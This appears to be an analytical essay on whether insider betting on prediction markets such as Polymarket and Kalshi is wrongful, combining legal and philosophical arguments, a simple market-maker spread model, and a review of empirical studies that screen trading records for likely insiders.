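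Robin Hanson's argument that insiders should be welcomed because they make prices more accurate poses a problem for Brudney's test. A fact that outsiders can discover by honest work is likely to reach the price without an insider's help, but one they cannot discover that way may reach it only when an insider trades or talks. The test therefore forbids the trades that add information no one else can supply. *Let insiders trade*, an opinion piece from the cryptocurrency news site Blockworks, takes this reasoning to its conclusion by proposing that warehouse managers bet on their company's earnings early in the quarter and the finance department late in it, so that the price reflects what each of them knows.

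A ban based on Brudney's test would exclude the clerk but still let prediction markets reward the engineer's knowledge, so the dilemma does not quite return. The ban would make forecasts worse mainly on questions whose answers somebody is keeping secret. A supporter of the test has to accept these worse forecasts and explain what bettors gain in return.

The philosopher Jennifer Moore, in *What Is Really Unethical About Insider Trading?* (1990), doubts that unequal access is unfair. Following Frank Easterbrook, she argues that access is a matter of degree, because people differ in how much time, effort and money they would need to get the information. A manager knows more about a company than its shareholders do, and a doctor knows more about medicine than a patient, because people specialise, and nobody thinks specialisation unfair. Brudney could reply that a shareholder who wants to know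 about Timmins by Friday cannot become a geologist at the company in time, and so in practice has no access.

That reply has some force, but the word "lawfully" in the test causes a deeper difficulty. Outsiders cannot lawfully read the bridge schedule because it is the construction company's confidential document. If the company published it, or let staff bet on it as a perk, the clerk's advantage over the public might be just as great for an hour or two, but it would be harder to say what he had done wrong. Blackmun accepted that permission would make no difference, and said he would have convicted Chiarella even if the bidders had approved. Anyone who finds that too harsh is objecting to the misuse of the company's secret rather than to the sellers' ignorance. Moore reached a similar conclusion about shares, arguing that the real wrong is the damage to relationships of trust within a business.

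### Who loses when an insider buys

In the fairness argument, the victim is the person who trades with the insider. Macey and Enriques, following the legal scholar Henry Manne, answer that most people who sell to an insider would have sold anyway, and get a better price because the insider is buying. Prediction markets are a good place to check this claim because the final payment is fixed.

Suppose that a "yes" contract on an unlikely event trades at 7 cents. An insider who knows that the event will happen buys 1,000 contracts, raising the price to 9 cents. For simplicity, assume that every purchase is at 9 cents. The event happens, and each contract pays a dollar.

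| | Without the insider | With the insider | Difference per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder who would have sold anyway | sells "yes" at 7 cents | sells "yes" at 9 cents | gains 2 cents |
| Bettor drawn in by the rise | does not trade | pays 91 cents for "no" and gets nothing | loses 91 cents |
| Buyer who would pay 7 cents but not 9 | pays 7 cents and collects a dollar | does not trade | misses a gain of 93 cents |

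The holder in the first row misses out on the dollar, but would have done so without the insider too. Blockworks is referring to this kind of trader when it calls insider trading a victimless crime. The bettor in the second row puts the chance of the event at 7 per cent and sees no reason to trade at 7 cents. At 9 cents, betting against the event appears to offer an average profit of 2 cents a contract, so the bettor does so and loses the whole 91-cent stake. Without the insider, this bettor would not have traded.

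Now suppose that 600 of the insider's contracts came from people who would have sold anyway and 400 from people drawn in by the rise in price. The insider pays $90 and collects $1,000, a profit of $910. The people who would have sold anyway are $12 better off. The people drawn in lose $364. The buyers whom the insider outbid would have bought the 600 contracts at 7 cents, so they miss out on a gain of $558. Everyone else is therefore worse off by a total of $910 ($364 plus $558 minus $12), which equals the insider's profit.

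Macey and Enriques are right about the planned sellers, but if they mean that no one loses money, they are wrong, because the insider's profit has to come from somebody. A different mix of sellers only changes who loses. Sellers drawn in by the price rise the insider causes may be a larger group on prediction markets than on share markets. Many shareholders sell because they need the money, whereas most people who bet against an event do so because they think the price is too high.

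In this example, however, most of the loss falls on people who did not trade with the insider or anyone else, and who do not know they lost anything. Some of the insider's counterparties gained. On an anonymous exchange, it is hard to tell which sellers were attracted by the price, so even a court that wanted to compensate the victims would struggle to find them. The figures would also be the same if the buyer were the anthem bettor with his stopwatch, so they cannot show what makes the insider's bet wrongful.

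### What bettors agree to

People who lose at poker to a better player have no complaint, because they agreed to play. In the 1990s Shefrin and his colleague Meir Statman developed a scale of fairness for financial markets, which helps show how far this argument holds. The weakest standard requires only that people take part voluntarily and understand that the buyer must beware. The second requires truthful information, and the third requires that nobody hold private information. Higher standards include equal ability to process information and protection from one's own impulses. Shefrin thinks prediction markets at best meet the second standard. He cites *Wall Street Journal* figures showing that 0.1 per cent of Polymarket accounts make 67 per cent of the profits, and that Kalshi has 2.9 losing users for every winner.

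Consent is a better answer to the objection about unequal information on prediction markets than it would be for shares. Macey and Enriques point out that households practically have to own shares to save for retirement, while hardly anyone needs to bet on a bridge. An adult who chooses to bet in a market known for a few skilled winners and many losers accepts the risk of trading against the engineer, who knows more.

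That adult's acceptance of the risk of trading against the clerk depends on what he or she had reason to expect. A boxer consents to hard punches, but he consents to a weight in his opponent's glove only if both men know the rules allow it. Blockworks examined Polymarket's terms in September 2025 and found bans on practices such as wash trading but no mention of insider trading, which it took as a hopeful sign. By December, according to Jacobs and colleagues, Kalshi's rulebook barred insiders with access to secret information about a contract. A Kalshi customer that winter could reasonably expect the clerk not to trade, whereas a Polymarket customer who had read the September terms had less reason to expect this.

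A platform that advertises fair play therefore changes the answer. It invites customers to stake money on the understanding that no insiders are taking part, and an insider who has accepted the same terms exploits that understanding. The customer then has a good complaint, but it is about a broken promise, and a platform could promise almost anything. DraftKings Predictions bars customers who have any information "that is not publicly available" if the company decides that the information could give them an advantage. Read literally, this covers the man with the stopwatch. He would be breaking his contract if he bet there, and the company could reasonably close his account, but a private company's terms of service cannot on their own make his bet a crime.

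## Harm to the market as the wrong

Economists who defend the ban on insider trading in shares argue that such trading makes companies and share markets work worse, harming people who never traded with the insiders. They rarely appeal to fairness. Macey and Enriques identify four of these harms in the economic literature and ask whether insider betting on prediction markets causes them too.

### Four harms to companies and investors

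An insider's trading can make information less valuable to the company that paid to produce it. A bidder may spend heavily to find companies worth more than their share price. If one of its employees buys a target's shares first, the price rises and the research loses its value, so bidders who expect this will do less research.

Insiders can also disrupt a company's plans. While Texas Gulf Sulphur was still buying land around its drill hole at Timmins, its employees' share purchases could have alerted the landowners and raised the price of the remaining land. Similarly, an employee who buys a takeover target's shares can make the bid more expensive or cause it to fail.

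Insider trading also distorts managers' incentives. A manager who is free to trade can profit from bad news as easily as from good, by selling before it comes out. Such a manager gains from choosing projects with highly uncertain results, and from delaying an announcement while still buying shares.

The remaining harm affects everyone who trades. A market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at posted prices, loses money to insiders. It can't tell which customers are insiders, so it widens the spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices, for every customer. Investors who expect to pay more to trade will pay less for new shares, which makes it more expensive for companies to raise capital.

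### What carries over to event contracts

Macey and Enriques think that the first three harms matter only for contracts on company events, such as a merger, where a bet can substitute for buying the company's shares. The bridge contract supports this view on research and incentives. The construction company drew up its schedule to run the project, and would still do so even if every clerk in the office used it to bet. The clerk has no projects to choose and no announcement to delay. The site manager does have a motive to run the works badly, but that is a problem of outcome control and would exist even if she had no inside information.

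They dismiss the disruption of plans too quickly. They accept that people might infer real plans from bets, but decide that the harm has "no meaningful analogue" outside company events because nobody there is secretly buying up land. Armies also have plans that depend on surprise. A sudden rise in the contract on Maduro's removal could have warned him that a raid was coming. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* that Senator Elissa Slotkin, who has co-sponsored a bill to bar government employees from these markets, called a soldier's bet before a mission an "operational risk". The bets on Maduro apparently had little effect on the price, but a larger or clumsier bettor might have moved it. That would harm the army, however, not the market, and the soldier could have done the same damage by talking to a reporter.

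Macey and Enriques accept that insiders widen spreads in every kind of event contract, which makes betting more expensive and may drive some casual bettors away. But they consider the loss different from the loss in share markets. A saver who pays more to trade shares has less for retirement, and a company that pays more for capital builds less, while a bettor who gives up loses some entertainment. Macey and Enriques would leave the problem to the exchanges, which earn their money from trading fees and so have good reason to keep their customers.

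### Manne, Hanson and the price as the product

The classic defence of insider trading is Henry Manne's book *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966). Manne argued that insiders' trades move a share price towards the company's true value before any announcement. He also argued that the profits are a good way to pay the entrepreneurs inside the company, whose discoveries may be worth far more than any salary.

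The argument about pay does not suit prediction markets. The clerk, for example, only did some typing for the reopening of the bridge. Macey and Enriques report Stephen Bainbridge's objection that, even in companies, an insider's profits bear no reliable relation to what the insider contributed, and people who contributed nothing can collect them too.

Manne's argument that insider trading makes prices more accurate is stronger for event contracts than for shares. A share market is useful to companies and savers even when its prices are somewhat wrong, but Macey and Enriques call the price of an event contract the market's "entire social product". If the price carries no information, the market only transfers money between gamblers. On this view, a clerk who pushes the bridge contract from 60 cents towards a dollar improves the only thing the market produces for the public.

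Robin Hanson is the best-known advocate of this view, though he reached it without relying on Manne. Hanson (2007), in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, was concerned with markets that companies might run for their own staff. Employees who know something the company needs to know, such as whether a product will be late, often gain by withholding or distorting it. A betting market would pay them to reveal it. But a market on the most valuable questions, open to all employees, would give every one of them inside information about the company's shares, and some managers cited insider trading rules as a reason not to set one up.

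The paper is more cautious about insiders than Hanson's recent remarks. It accepts that ordinary people lose on average to better-informed traders and so trade less. One remedy it discusses is to make well-informed traders announce each trade with less-informed people in advance, perhaps by an hour, so that prices could adjust before the insider bought. By April 2026 Hanson was telling Roytburg, of insiders on public prediction markets, "You want them trading," because the markets exist to produce accurate prices. In *On Prediction Market Regulation*, a comment to the CFTC posted on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares the markets to journalism and academia, which also tempt people to reveal secrets. He asks regulators to restrict prediction markets only on clear evidence of harm.

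How much this argument justifies depends on what people can do with a better forecast. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), written by a self-described optimist about the markets, finds that the vast majority of bets are on questions unlikely to produce useful information, such as who will win a match. As an example of a marginal gain, Roytburg notes that the markets revealed Lady Gaga's surprise Super Bowl appearance a day early.

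How much an insider's bet helps other people also depends on when he makes it. If the clerk bets in May, the owner of the café beside the bridge can see the price rise and hire staff for July. If he bets on the evening of 28 June, she learns almost nothing that she would not see for herself the next morning. If the contract stands at 60 cents on both dates, he makes the same profit either way, because an insider's winnings depend on how wrong the price is and not on how useful the correction is to others.

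### What insiders cost everyone else

The best reply to Hanson is that, although a prediction market is meant to produce an informative price, traders who know less pay for it when they lose money to insiders. Insiders can profit only if such traders take the other side. If those traders leave, insiders have no one to trade with, and the price never reflects what insiders know.

The standard model of this problem comes from Glosten and Milgrom's *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (1985). They showed that a spread arises even when the market maker expects no profit, because some customers know more than it does. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) applies the model to contracts on yes-or-no questions.

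In a simple model, a contract pays $1 if the answer is "yes", which has a probability of one half. Traders arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one contract. A share *m* of them are insiders, who know the answer and buy if it is "yes" and sell if it is "no". The others don't know the answer and are equally likely to buy or sell. The market maker posts an ask, the price at which it will sell, and a bid, the price at which it will buy. Competition from other market makers keeps its expected profit at zero.

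If the answer is "yes", the next trader is a buyer with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, or (1 + *m*)/2. If the answer is "no", only an uninformed trader would buy, so the probability is (1 − *m*)/2. Because the two answers are equally likely, half of all traders are buyers, and by Bayes' rule the probability of "yes" after a purchase is also (1 + *m*)/2. The contract just sold is therefore worth (1 + *m*)/2 dollars on average, and the market maker must ask that price to break even. The same reasoning for a sale gives a bid of (1 − *m*)/2, so the spread is *m*.

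When one trader in five is an insider (*m* = 0.2), the ask is 60 cents and the bid is 40 cents. An uninformed buyer pays 60 cents for a contract worth 50 cents on average, and an uninformed seller gets 40 cents for it. Each loses 10 cents on average, or half the spread. *The Privacy Subsidy in Market Microstructure* (2026) derives this result for the general case. An insider gains 40 cents, either by buying a contract for 60 cents that pays a dollar or by selling a contract for 40 cents that pays nothing. Over 100 trades, the market maker's account looks like this:

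| Customers | Trades | Market maker's average result per trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 20 | loses 40 cents | −$8 |
| Uninformed traders | 80 | gains 10 cents | +$8 |
| All | 100 | 0 | $0 |

The market maker breaks even, and the uninformed traders together pay the insiders' $8 through the spread on every trade, whether or not an insider was involved.

The same model also illustrates Hanson's side of the argument. After one purchase at 60 cents, the market maker puts the chance of "yes" at 60 per cent, and its next quotes are 50 and 69 cents. Each purchase multiplies the odds on "yes" by (1 + *m*)/(1 − *m*), which is 1.5 here, and each sale divides them by the same number. Six more purchases than sales raise the estimate from 50 to about 92 per cent. If *m* were 0.4, three more would raise it to 93 per cent. With more insiders, the forecast therefore improves faster, but people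 who bet without knowing the answer pay higher prices.

### How trading can dry up

So far the uninformed traders have kept betting however much they lose, but real people have limits. Suppose that 80 uninformed traders enjoy betting, or want insurance, enough to accept some average loss on each trade. The most they will accept is 8 cents for 30 of them, 12 cents for another 20, and 15 cents for the remaining 30. Twenty insiders trade alongside them, and everybody trades equally often.

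| Uninformed traders | Insiders' share | Bid and ask | Average loss per uninformed trade | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 40 and 60 cents | 10 cents | the 30 with a limit of 8 cents |
| 50 | 29% | 36 and 64 cents | 14 cents | the 20 with a limit of 12 cents |
| 30 | 40% | 30 and 70 cents | 20 cents | the 30 with a limit of 15 cents |
| 0 | 100% | 0 and 100 cents | no trades | |

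Every departure raises the insiders' share, which widens the spread and drives out the next group. Once all the uninformed traders have left, twenty people know the answer but none of them can profit by revealing it, so the forecast is no better than a coin toss. A single extra insider can cause this collapse. With 15 insiders the loss is 7.9 cents and all 80 uninformed traders stay, but with 16 it is 8.3 cents, the first group leaves, and the market unravels completely. These limits are invented, and a more even spread of limits could let the market settle at a smaller size. But the danger is part of the theory. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Asymmetric Information and Bid-Ask Spreads in the Eurocurrency Markets* states Glosten and Milgrom's result on the condition that an equilibrium exists, and in a market that has unravelled there is no trade on which the market maker could break even.

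In the simulations of *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), by contrast, market makers tended to do better as more of the market became informed. When few traders were informed, the price could stray far from the asset's true value and then reverse sharply, leaving market makers with positions they couldn't sell in time. But the simulated market was for an ordinary asset, whose price a market maker can follow up and down, whereas an event contract ends at zero or a dollar. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) explains that the market maker has no underlying asset to hedge with, and that the danger of being caught with the wrong position is greatest near the end of the contract. This is also when insiders trade if they learn the answer shortly before everyone else.

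Hanson argued in 2007 that prices can be informative even at very low volume, as long as a few people with relevant knowledge have some reason to trade, and that a sponsor can give them one by subsidising the market. A city that wanted a reliable estimate of when its bridge would reopen could get one by putting up a few thousand dollars for well-informed people to win. Kalshi and Polymarket, however, depend on fees from people who bet with their own money, so they do need many traders.

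### Skilled outsiders do the same damage

Because *m* includes everyone who knows the answer, this argument gives no special reason to punish the clerk. If the retired engineer is as certain as he is, her bets widen the spread just as much as his. People like her probably do most of the damage. Macey and Enriques cite a study of Polymarket by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues, which found that about 3 per cent of accounts were persistently skilled at trading on public information and that their profits came from the losses of the rest of the crowd. The same study attributed only about 0.2 per cent of volume to likely insiders. If the wrong is driving away uninformed bettors, the skilled traders are the worst offenders, even though they are the people who make the markets accurate.

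The argument has the same weakness in share markets. Hedge funds also profit at the expense of ordinary investors and widen spreads, but no one proposes to imprison their analysts for their skill. Adverse selection alone therefore does not explain what is wrong with insider trading in shares, and the argument is subject to the dilemma.

A better version of the argument is about what the market gets in return for the money that informed traders win. It uses Kronman's distinction between information that people work to acquire, as the engineer did, and information that they get without working for it, as the clerk did. Uninformed bettors will leave if they lose too much, so money that goes to the clerk can't reward people who do research. Suppose that half of the 20 informed traders in the first example are clerks and half are engineers. If the exchange keeps the clerks out, *m* falls from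 20 in 100 to 10 in 90. The average loss on an uninformed trade drops from 10 cents to 5.6, and an engineer's profit on each contract rises from 40 cents to 44.

This version escapes the dilemma. It distinguishes the clerk from the engineer, and it applies to event contracts as well as to shares. But it supports a ban only where research by outsiders could replace what the insiders know. Where it couldn't, excluding insiders saves uninformed traders some money but gives the public a worse forecast. Like Kronman's distinction, it also treats the neighbour who saw the road-marking van like the clerk.

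This shows that an exchange might run a better market without clerks, which is a reason for the exchange to exclude them but not obviously a reason to punish anyone. An exchange could also use Hanson's rule of advance notice, which would spare uninformed traders most of their losses while still letting insiders' knowledge affect the price. Husak demands the narrowest law that would work, which counts against prison while remedies like these remain untried.

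Supporters of a criminal ban could answer that the state punishes acts that do little harm individually, such as small tax frauds, when together they would ruin something people depend on. That is a fair answer, but they would then have to show that enough people depend on prediction markets. Their strongest argument is that businesses can use these markets to hedge. In the model with one insider in five, the café owner pays 60 cents for a "no" contract worth 50 cents on average, so insiders add a fifth to the price of her insurance. Few businesses buy such cover now, but if thousands did, the harm would begin to resemble the harm in share markets. Even then, a regulator could not use the spread to measure the damage insiders do, because it does not show how many traders are informed or how they got their information.

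### The leaked Nobel Peace Prize

The contract on the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize is a good test of these arguments because the winner was a secret that no outsider could have worked out with any confidence. The five members of the Norwegian Nobel Committee had reportedly made their choice on the Monday before the announcement on Friday 10 October. Shortly after midnight on the Friday, bets on María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader who went on to win, surged on Polymarket, according to Bloomberg's *Unusual Polymarket Bets on Peace Prize Winner Spur Probe* (2025). New Business Age's *Nobel Institute Confirms Leak of Peace Prize Winner* reports that her odds rose from 3.75 per cent to nearly 73 per cent in less than two hours. No expert or news outlet had named her among the favourites.

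Macey and Enriques think the price movement shows the system working as it should, and they attribute anything troubling to the institute's failure to guard its own secret. They are right about the price by the usual measures of accuracy. The Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the result, fell from about 0.93 to 0.07, where zero is perfect. But the score doesn't measure how useful the forecast was. The public learned the probable winner a few hours before the official announcement. Journalists could have used that time to start a profile of Machado, but it is hard to think of anyone else who would have benefited from the early news. The institute did benefit in one unintended way, since it might never have discovered the breach if nobody had bet on the leaked information.

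People who had sold Machado contracts for a few cents paid for this improvement. A ban would have spared them the loss, but it would not have protected honest research, because research was not going to reveal her name. Keeping insiders out so that engineers can earn a living is therefore no reason to punish whoever placed the first bet.

The institute's director, Kristian Berg Harpviken, told Bloomberg that a criminal seemed to have used the institute's information to make money. His complaint was about that, not about spreads or forecasts. By January 2026, an inquiry involving one of Norway's intelligence agencies had pointed to digital espionage as the likely cause of the leak but had not identified a culprit, according to *Nobel Committee says Peace Prize winner likely revealed early by digital spying* (Fouche, 2026). Harpviken did not know whether the aim was to make money or to discredit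 the prize. If a hacker placed the first bet, that person resembles the burglar in the construction company's office more than the clerk. Others then joined in, until the bets reached about $2.2 million, and many of them may have known only that the price was moving.

The episode also gives a rough check on the fear that insiders drive other traders out of a market. Trading continued after the notorious leak, and by 7 October 2026 the contract on the next peace prize had passed $26.7 million in trades, more than the previous year's, according to Nader (2026), in *2026 Nobel Peace Prize Odds*, an article in TIME's partner content. But trading on prediction markets as a whole had grown enormously over the same year, so we can't tell from the total how many people the leak put off, or whether those who stayed knew they might be trading against insiders.

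## What trading records show about insiders

Polymarket's original platform records every trade on a public blockchain, so anyone can check how its bettors have done. The record shows the time, price and size of each trade and the account, or wallet, that made it, but not the owner's name. In 2026 several groups of researchers searched these records for insiders.

### Why winning often proves little

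Compare two people who each make 100 bets of one contract.

| | Average price paid | Bets won | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of favourites | 90 cents | 88 | −$2 |
| Buyer of long shots | 10 cents | 14 | +$4 |

A trader can win most bets and still lose money. Someone who pays 90 cents for a contract that pays $1 should win nine times in ten without any special knowledge, so a win rate is informative only when compared with the prices paid. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* describes Joshua Della Vedova's study of 222 million trades, in which retail traders picked the winner 51.3 per cent of the time and still lost money. Automated traders picked the winner about half the time and earned $133 million because they traded at better prices.

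Luck is also a problem, because there are so many accounts. If 1.72 million people each made ten even-odds bets by tossing a coin, about 1,700 would win all ten, and any of those records would look suspicious on its own.

### Separating skill from luck

Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung used simulations to distinguish skill from luck in every Polymarket transaction from 2023 to 2025, covering 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion in trading. As Nechepurenko (2026) explains in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, the test keeps the events, prices, sizes and times of each account's trades but randomises, event by event, whether the account bought or sold. This is repeated 10,000 times, and an account counts as skilled if fewer than 5 per cent of the simulated histories did as well as the real one.

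About 3 per cent of accounts passed the test for skill. Another 29 per cent made money without passing and were classed as lucky. The remaining two thirds or so lost money. Stephanie's *Polymarket's "smart money" is just 3% of users, study finds* reports that only 12 per cent of the top earners were in the skilled group. About 60 per cent of the lucky winners lost money on a different sample of events.

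Some accounts pass a test like this by luck, so the best evidence of skill is passing again on different events. Of the accounts that passed on one set of events, 44 per cent passed again on another, compared with about 5 per cent if they had all been lucky the first time. In earlier studies of mutual funds, only about 10 per cent of the managers classed as skilled kept that status.

The skilled accounts' trades predict both the next price movement and the final result, so the paper credits this minority, rather than the crowd, with making prices accurate. Macey and Enriques add that these accounts traded in 78 markets on average, which suggests that they make their money from analysis rather than secrets. That is probably true of most of them. But the test takes an account's choice of events as given and measures only whether it picked the right side, so an official who bet on a dozen secrets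 would count as skilled. Nechepurenko points out that a fast reader of basketball injury news and an official with classified information could both pass.

### The accounts flagged as insiders

The paper's April draft looked for insiders separately. It flagged accounts that opened within seven days before an event, traded only on that event, stopped once it was settled, and had at least $1,000 in both volume and profit. The 1,950 flagged accounts made roughly $29 million in total, an average of about $15,000 each, but the median profit was $2,758.

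The version of 25 June flags 967 accounts, about half as many. As Macey and Enriques describe it, the newer screen checks for implausibly strong records in markets where insiders are likely, suspicious timing, and a willingness to buy at almost any price. The flagged accounts made up 0.2 per cent of trading volume and 1.3 per cent of profits, and appeared in 6 per cent of markets. Macey and Enriques conclude that insider trading is "localized and sporadic rather than pervasive". For comparison, they cite an estimate that insiders in share markets trade ahead of one in five mergers and one in twenty earnings announcements.

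The comparison averages over all markets, which makes insider trading look rarer than it is where there are secrets to trade on. Sport and cryptocurrency make up almost four fifths of Polymarket's contracts, and on many of those nobody can know the answer in advance. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, considers insiders most plausible in markets on military action, regulatory decisions and company news, which together make up only 15 per cent of contracts.

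A newer study, *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that insiders are not the main winners. It analysed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1 per cent of profitable users took 76.5 per cent of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted prices and waited for others to accept them. After examining the most successful accounts in detail, the researchers thought insider trading was unlikely to explain those accounts' results.

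### The 210,718 suspicious pairs

In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, the law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir searched much more widely, screening Polymarket trades from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each wallet separately for each market it traded, because an insider may have inside knowledge of only one event. In their earlier draft, the score combined five signals: how large the bet was compared with other people's bets, how large it was for that trader, how profitable it was, how soon before the event it was placed, and whether the trader bet on only one side. The screen kept 210,718 wallet-market pairs.

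The main findings in that draft were a win rate of 69.9 per cent, which chance was very unlikely to produce, and $143 million in anomalous profit. Macey and Enriques report that the 8 August version keeps the same pairs but draws a different conclusion from them.

| | Earlier draft | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.9% "win rate" | 69.9% made a profit and 75.03% held the winning side |
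| Compared with | random chance | 74.35%, the rate implied by the prices paid |
| Margin | more than 60 standard deviations | about 0.7 percentage points |
| Profit | $143 million, "almost certainly a lower bound" | $143.0 million, neither a measure of insider profit nor a proven lower bound |

The new benchmark matters most because the flagged traders won three quarters of the time mainly by buying contracts already priced as likely to pay out. Among the 197,705 pairs whose markets have settled, the traders had only about 1,350 more wins than expected under that benchmark.

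The average combines very different results for high-scoring and low-scoring pairs, however. The pairs in the two highest-scoring tiers made $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while those in the two lowest made $52.8 million less. Some traders at the top evidently did much better than the odds implied. But if profitability helps to determine the score, some of those pairs are at the top because they won, and a group chosen partly for winning will look well informed even if it was only lucky.

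The top of the list also includes people who can't have known the outcome. According to Coinlive, most of the 20 most suspicious trades in the first draft concerned the 2024 American election. A campaign's private polls might have given someone an edge, but not knowledge of the result. The paper uses the term "informed" trading for reasons like this, and it now describes the flagged pairs as candidates for investigation, not a count of insiders.

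### Long shots on military action

Long-shot bets on military events on Polymarket have won more often than their prices implied. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the non-profit Anti-Corruption Data Collective, defined long shots as bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. It found that 14 per cent of them won overall, 25 per cent in political markets and 52 per cent in military ones. Prices of 35 cents or less imply a win rate of at most 35 per cent.

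Still, these bets are not independent. If 50 wallets buy before the same air strike, that is 50 wins from one event, and some of the owners may not have known about it beforehand. The group's follow-up report in August, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, shows how this happens. It sorted 12,355 wallets by their behaviour and called the most likely insiders "Orcas". These were highly successful wallets that bet on only one or two types of market. Around major military events, the Orcas bet first, and large traders and bots followed. The Orcas earned the highest returns on their money, but the followers took most of the total profit.

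In *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*, Chepkova (2026) describes a report that identified 152 suspicious wallets in military markets, which made $8 million. Someone who copies an unusual purchase they see on the public blockchain is using public information, but a simple screen could easily wrongly flag that person as an insider.

### How much leaks before the news

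*ForesightFlow* (2026), by Maksym Nechepurenko, a researcher at a company in Dubai, proposes a score for each market rather than each account. The score is the share of a contract's total price movement that took place before the public learned the news. Suppose the bridge contract opens at 40 cents, trades at 70 just before the company announces that the bridge has reopened, and pays a dollar. The price rose 30 cents of the eventual 60 before the news, so the score is 0.5.

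The score is unreliable for contracts with deadlines, because their prices tend to fall as time runs out. If the bridge contract had drifted down to 20 cents before a last-minute reopening, the score would be −20/60, or about −0.33, even if the clerk had bought several hundred contracts as the price fell.

The results mostly show how hard insider trading is to measure. Nechepurenko began with 12,708 contracts in the three categories where insiders are plausible and could compute a score for 88. Only 12 of those scores stayed stable when the assumed time of the news changed slightly. A second attempt to date the events gave the same day as the first in only 58 per cent of the cases checked.

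The method also worked on hardly any of the known cases, scoring only one of 32 contracts connected with publicly documented suspicions of insider trading. That contract, on whether the SEC would approve Bitcoin exchange-traded funds, scored 0.012, so hardly any of the price movement came before the news. Fourteen of the others, including all twelve about Venezuela, used words such as "strike" and "custody" that were too ambiguous for the event to be dated. The smaller *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) tested eighteen contracts on the conflict with Iran and also scored only one. That contract's score was 0.113 if measurement stopped at the first news report of American forces entering Iran, but −0.331 if it stopped an hour before the contract was settled.

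A market with a low score can still have insiders, because an insider can make a large profit without moving the price much, as happened with the bets on Maduro's removal. One account made a profit of $485,000 on a stake of about $38,500, paying an average of 7.4 cents a contract, according to Macey and Enriques.

### The person who knows one thing once

The skill test cannot detect an insider who makes a single bet, however large. With one event there are only two possible histories, the real one and its mirror image, so half the simulations do as well as a winning account. On average, at least one simulation in 2ⁿ matches an account that was right about all *n* events. Such an account needs at least five events to fall below the 5 per cent threshold, because four give 1/16 and five give 1/32, and the study sets its minimum at ten.

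The clearest example in the paper is three accounts that made a combined $626,484 on Maduro's removal, all of which the skill test classed as lucky. One of them earned $409,882, within a dollar of the profit alleged in the soldier's indictment.

The newer insider screen was designed to fill this gap, and it does flag the three Maduro accounts. But it picks out only accounts that behave like those three. If the clerk had bet $400 on the bridge from an account he already used for football, he would have matched none of the April rule's main conditions. Mitts and Ofir's screen would have missed him too, since it excluded positions below $500. Because the newer screen looks for strong records, it may even be better at catching repeat offenders. If the 6 per cent of markets refers to all 210,322 in the study, the 967 accounts must have traded in about 13 markets each on average, which does not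 fit someone with a single secret.

Macey and Enriques themselves argue that most insiders on prediction markets have only one secret to trade on, as when a television producer knows how the season ends or an aide knows that a candidate is about to withdraw. If they are right, the typical insider is the kind that the screens are worst at finding. In the August version of their study, Mitts and Ofir accordingly warn against treating a count from a strict screen as an upper limit. The figure of 0.2 per cent of volume is reasonable evidence that conspicuous insiders are rare, but weak evidence of how common discreet ones are.

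### An advantage is not a breach of duty

When insiders are rare, even a good screen can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 of 1.72 million accounts belong to insiders, and that a screen catches 60 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the other accounts. It would flag 600 insiders and about 1,720 innocent accounts, so roughly three quarters of the flagged accounts would be innocent. These error rates are invented, and Nechepurenko notes that nobody has measured the real ones for the April rule, which could also flag a newcomer who places one big bet during an election and never comes back, or an ordinary trader who opens a new account for each event to protect his privacy.

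A case from November 2026 shows how the mistake might happen. *The New York Times* raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races. Abrams (2026) looked at the trader's wider history and found that it suggested explanations other than insider trading (*Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting*).

Better screens would reduce these errors but could not settle the legal question. The retired engineer and the clerk might open accounts on the same evening, stake the same amount at the same price and never bet again. Their trading records would be identical, because they differ only in how they learned the date. Investigators can use a screen to choose which accounts to examine, but they need employment files, messages or witnesses to find out how each bettor learned the date.

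The screens measure unequal information, so the $143 million total represents the proceeds of crime only if it is a crime to trade while knowing more than other people. Anyone who cites the screens to show how much insider trading goes unpunished has assumed such a rule, known as a parity rule.

### Whether insiders improve prices in time

Robin Hanson's case for welcoming insiders depends on them making prices more accurate. Stephanie reports that in the April draft, the flagged accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times more per dollar than skilled traders did. Their net buying also predicted the next price change and the final outcome. Predicting the outcome is less impressive, since an account had to make at least $1,000 on its event to be flagged, and accounts selected for winning will naturally have bought the winning side. More importantly, the flagged accounts' trading volume did not significantly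 reduce the error in prices. The paper concludes that insiders trade on too few events to explain why the markets are accurate overall.

In the documented cases, the correction also came late. The news of Maduro's capture broke at about 10:00 UTC on 3 January. One of the three flagged accounts opened a week earlier, but the others opened only about twelve and six hours before the announcement. Before the American and Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026, an account called "Magamyman" placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news, when the market price implied a 17 per cent chance of a strike. It made about $553,000. Few members of the public could have acted on an hour's warning, though a military target could have.

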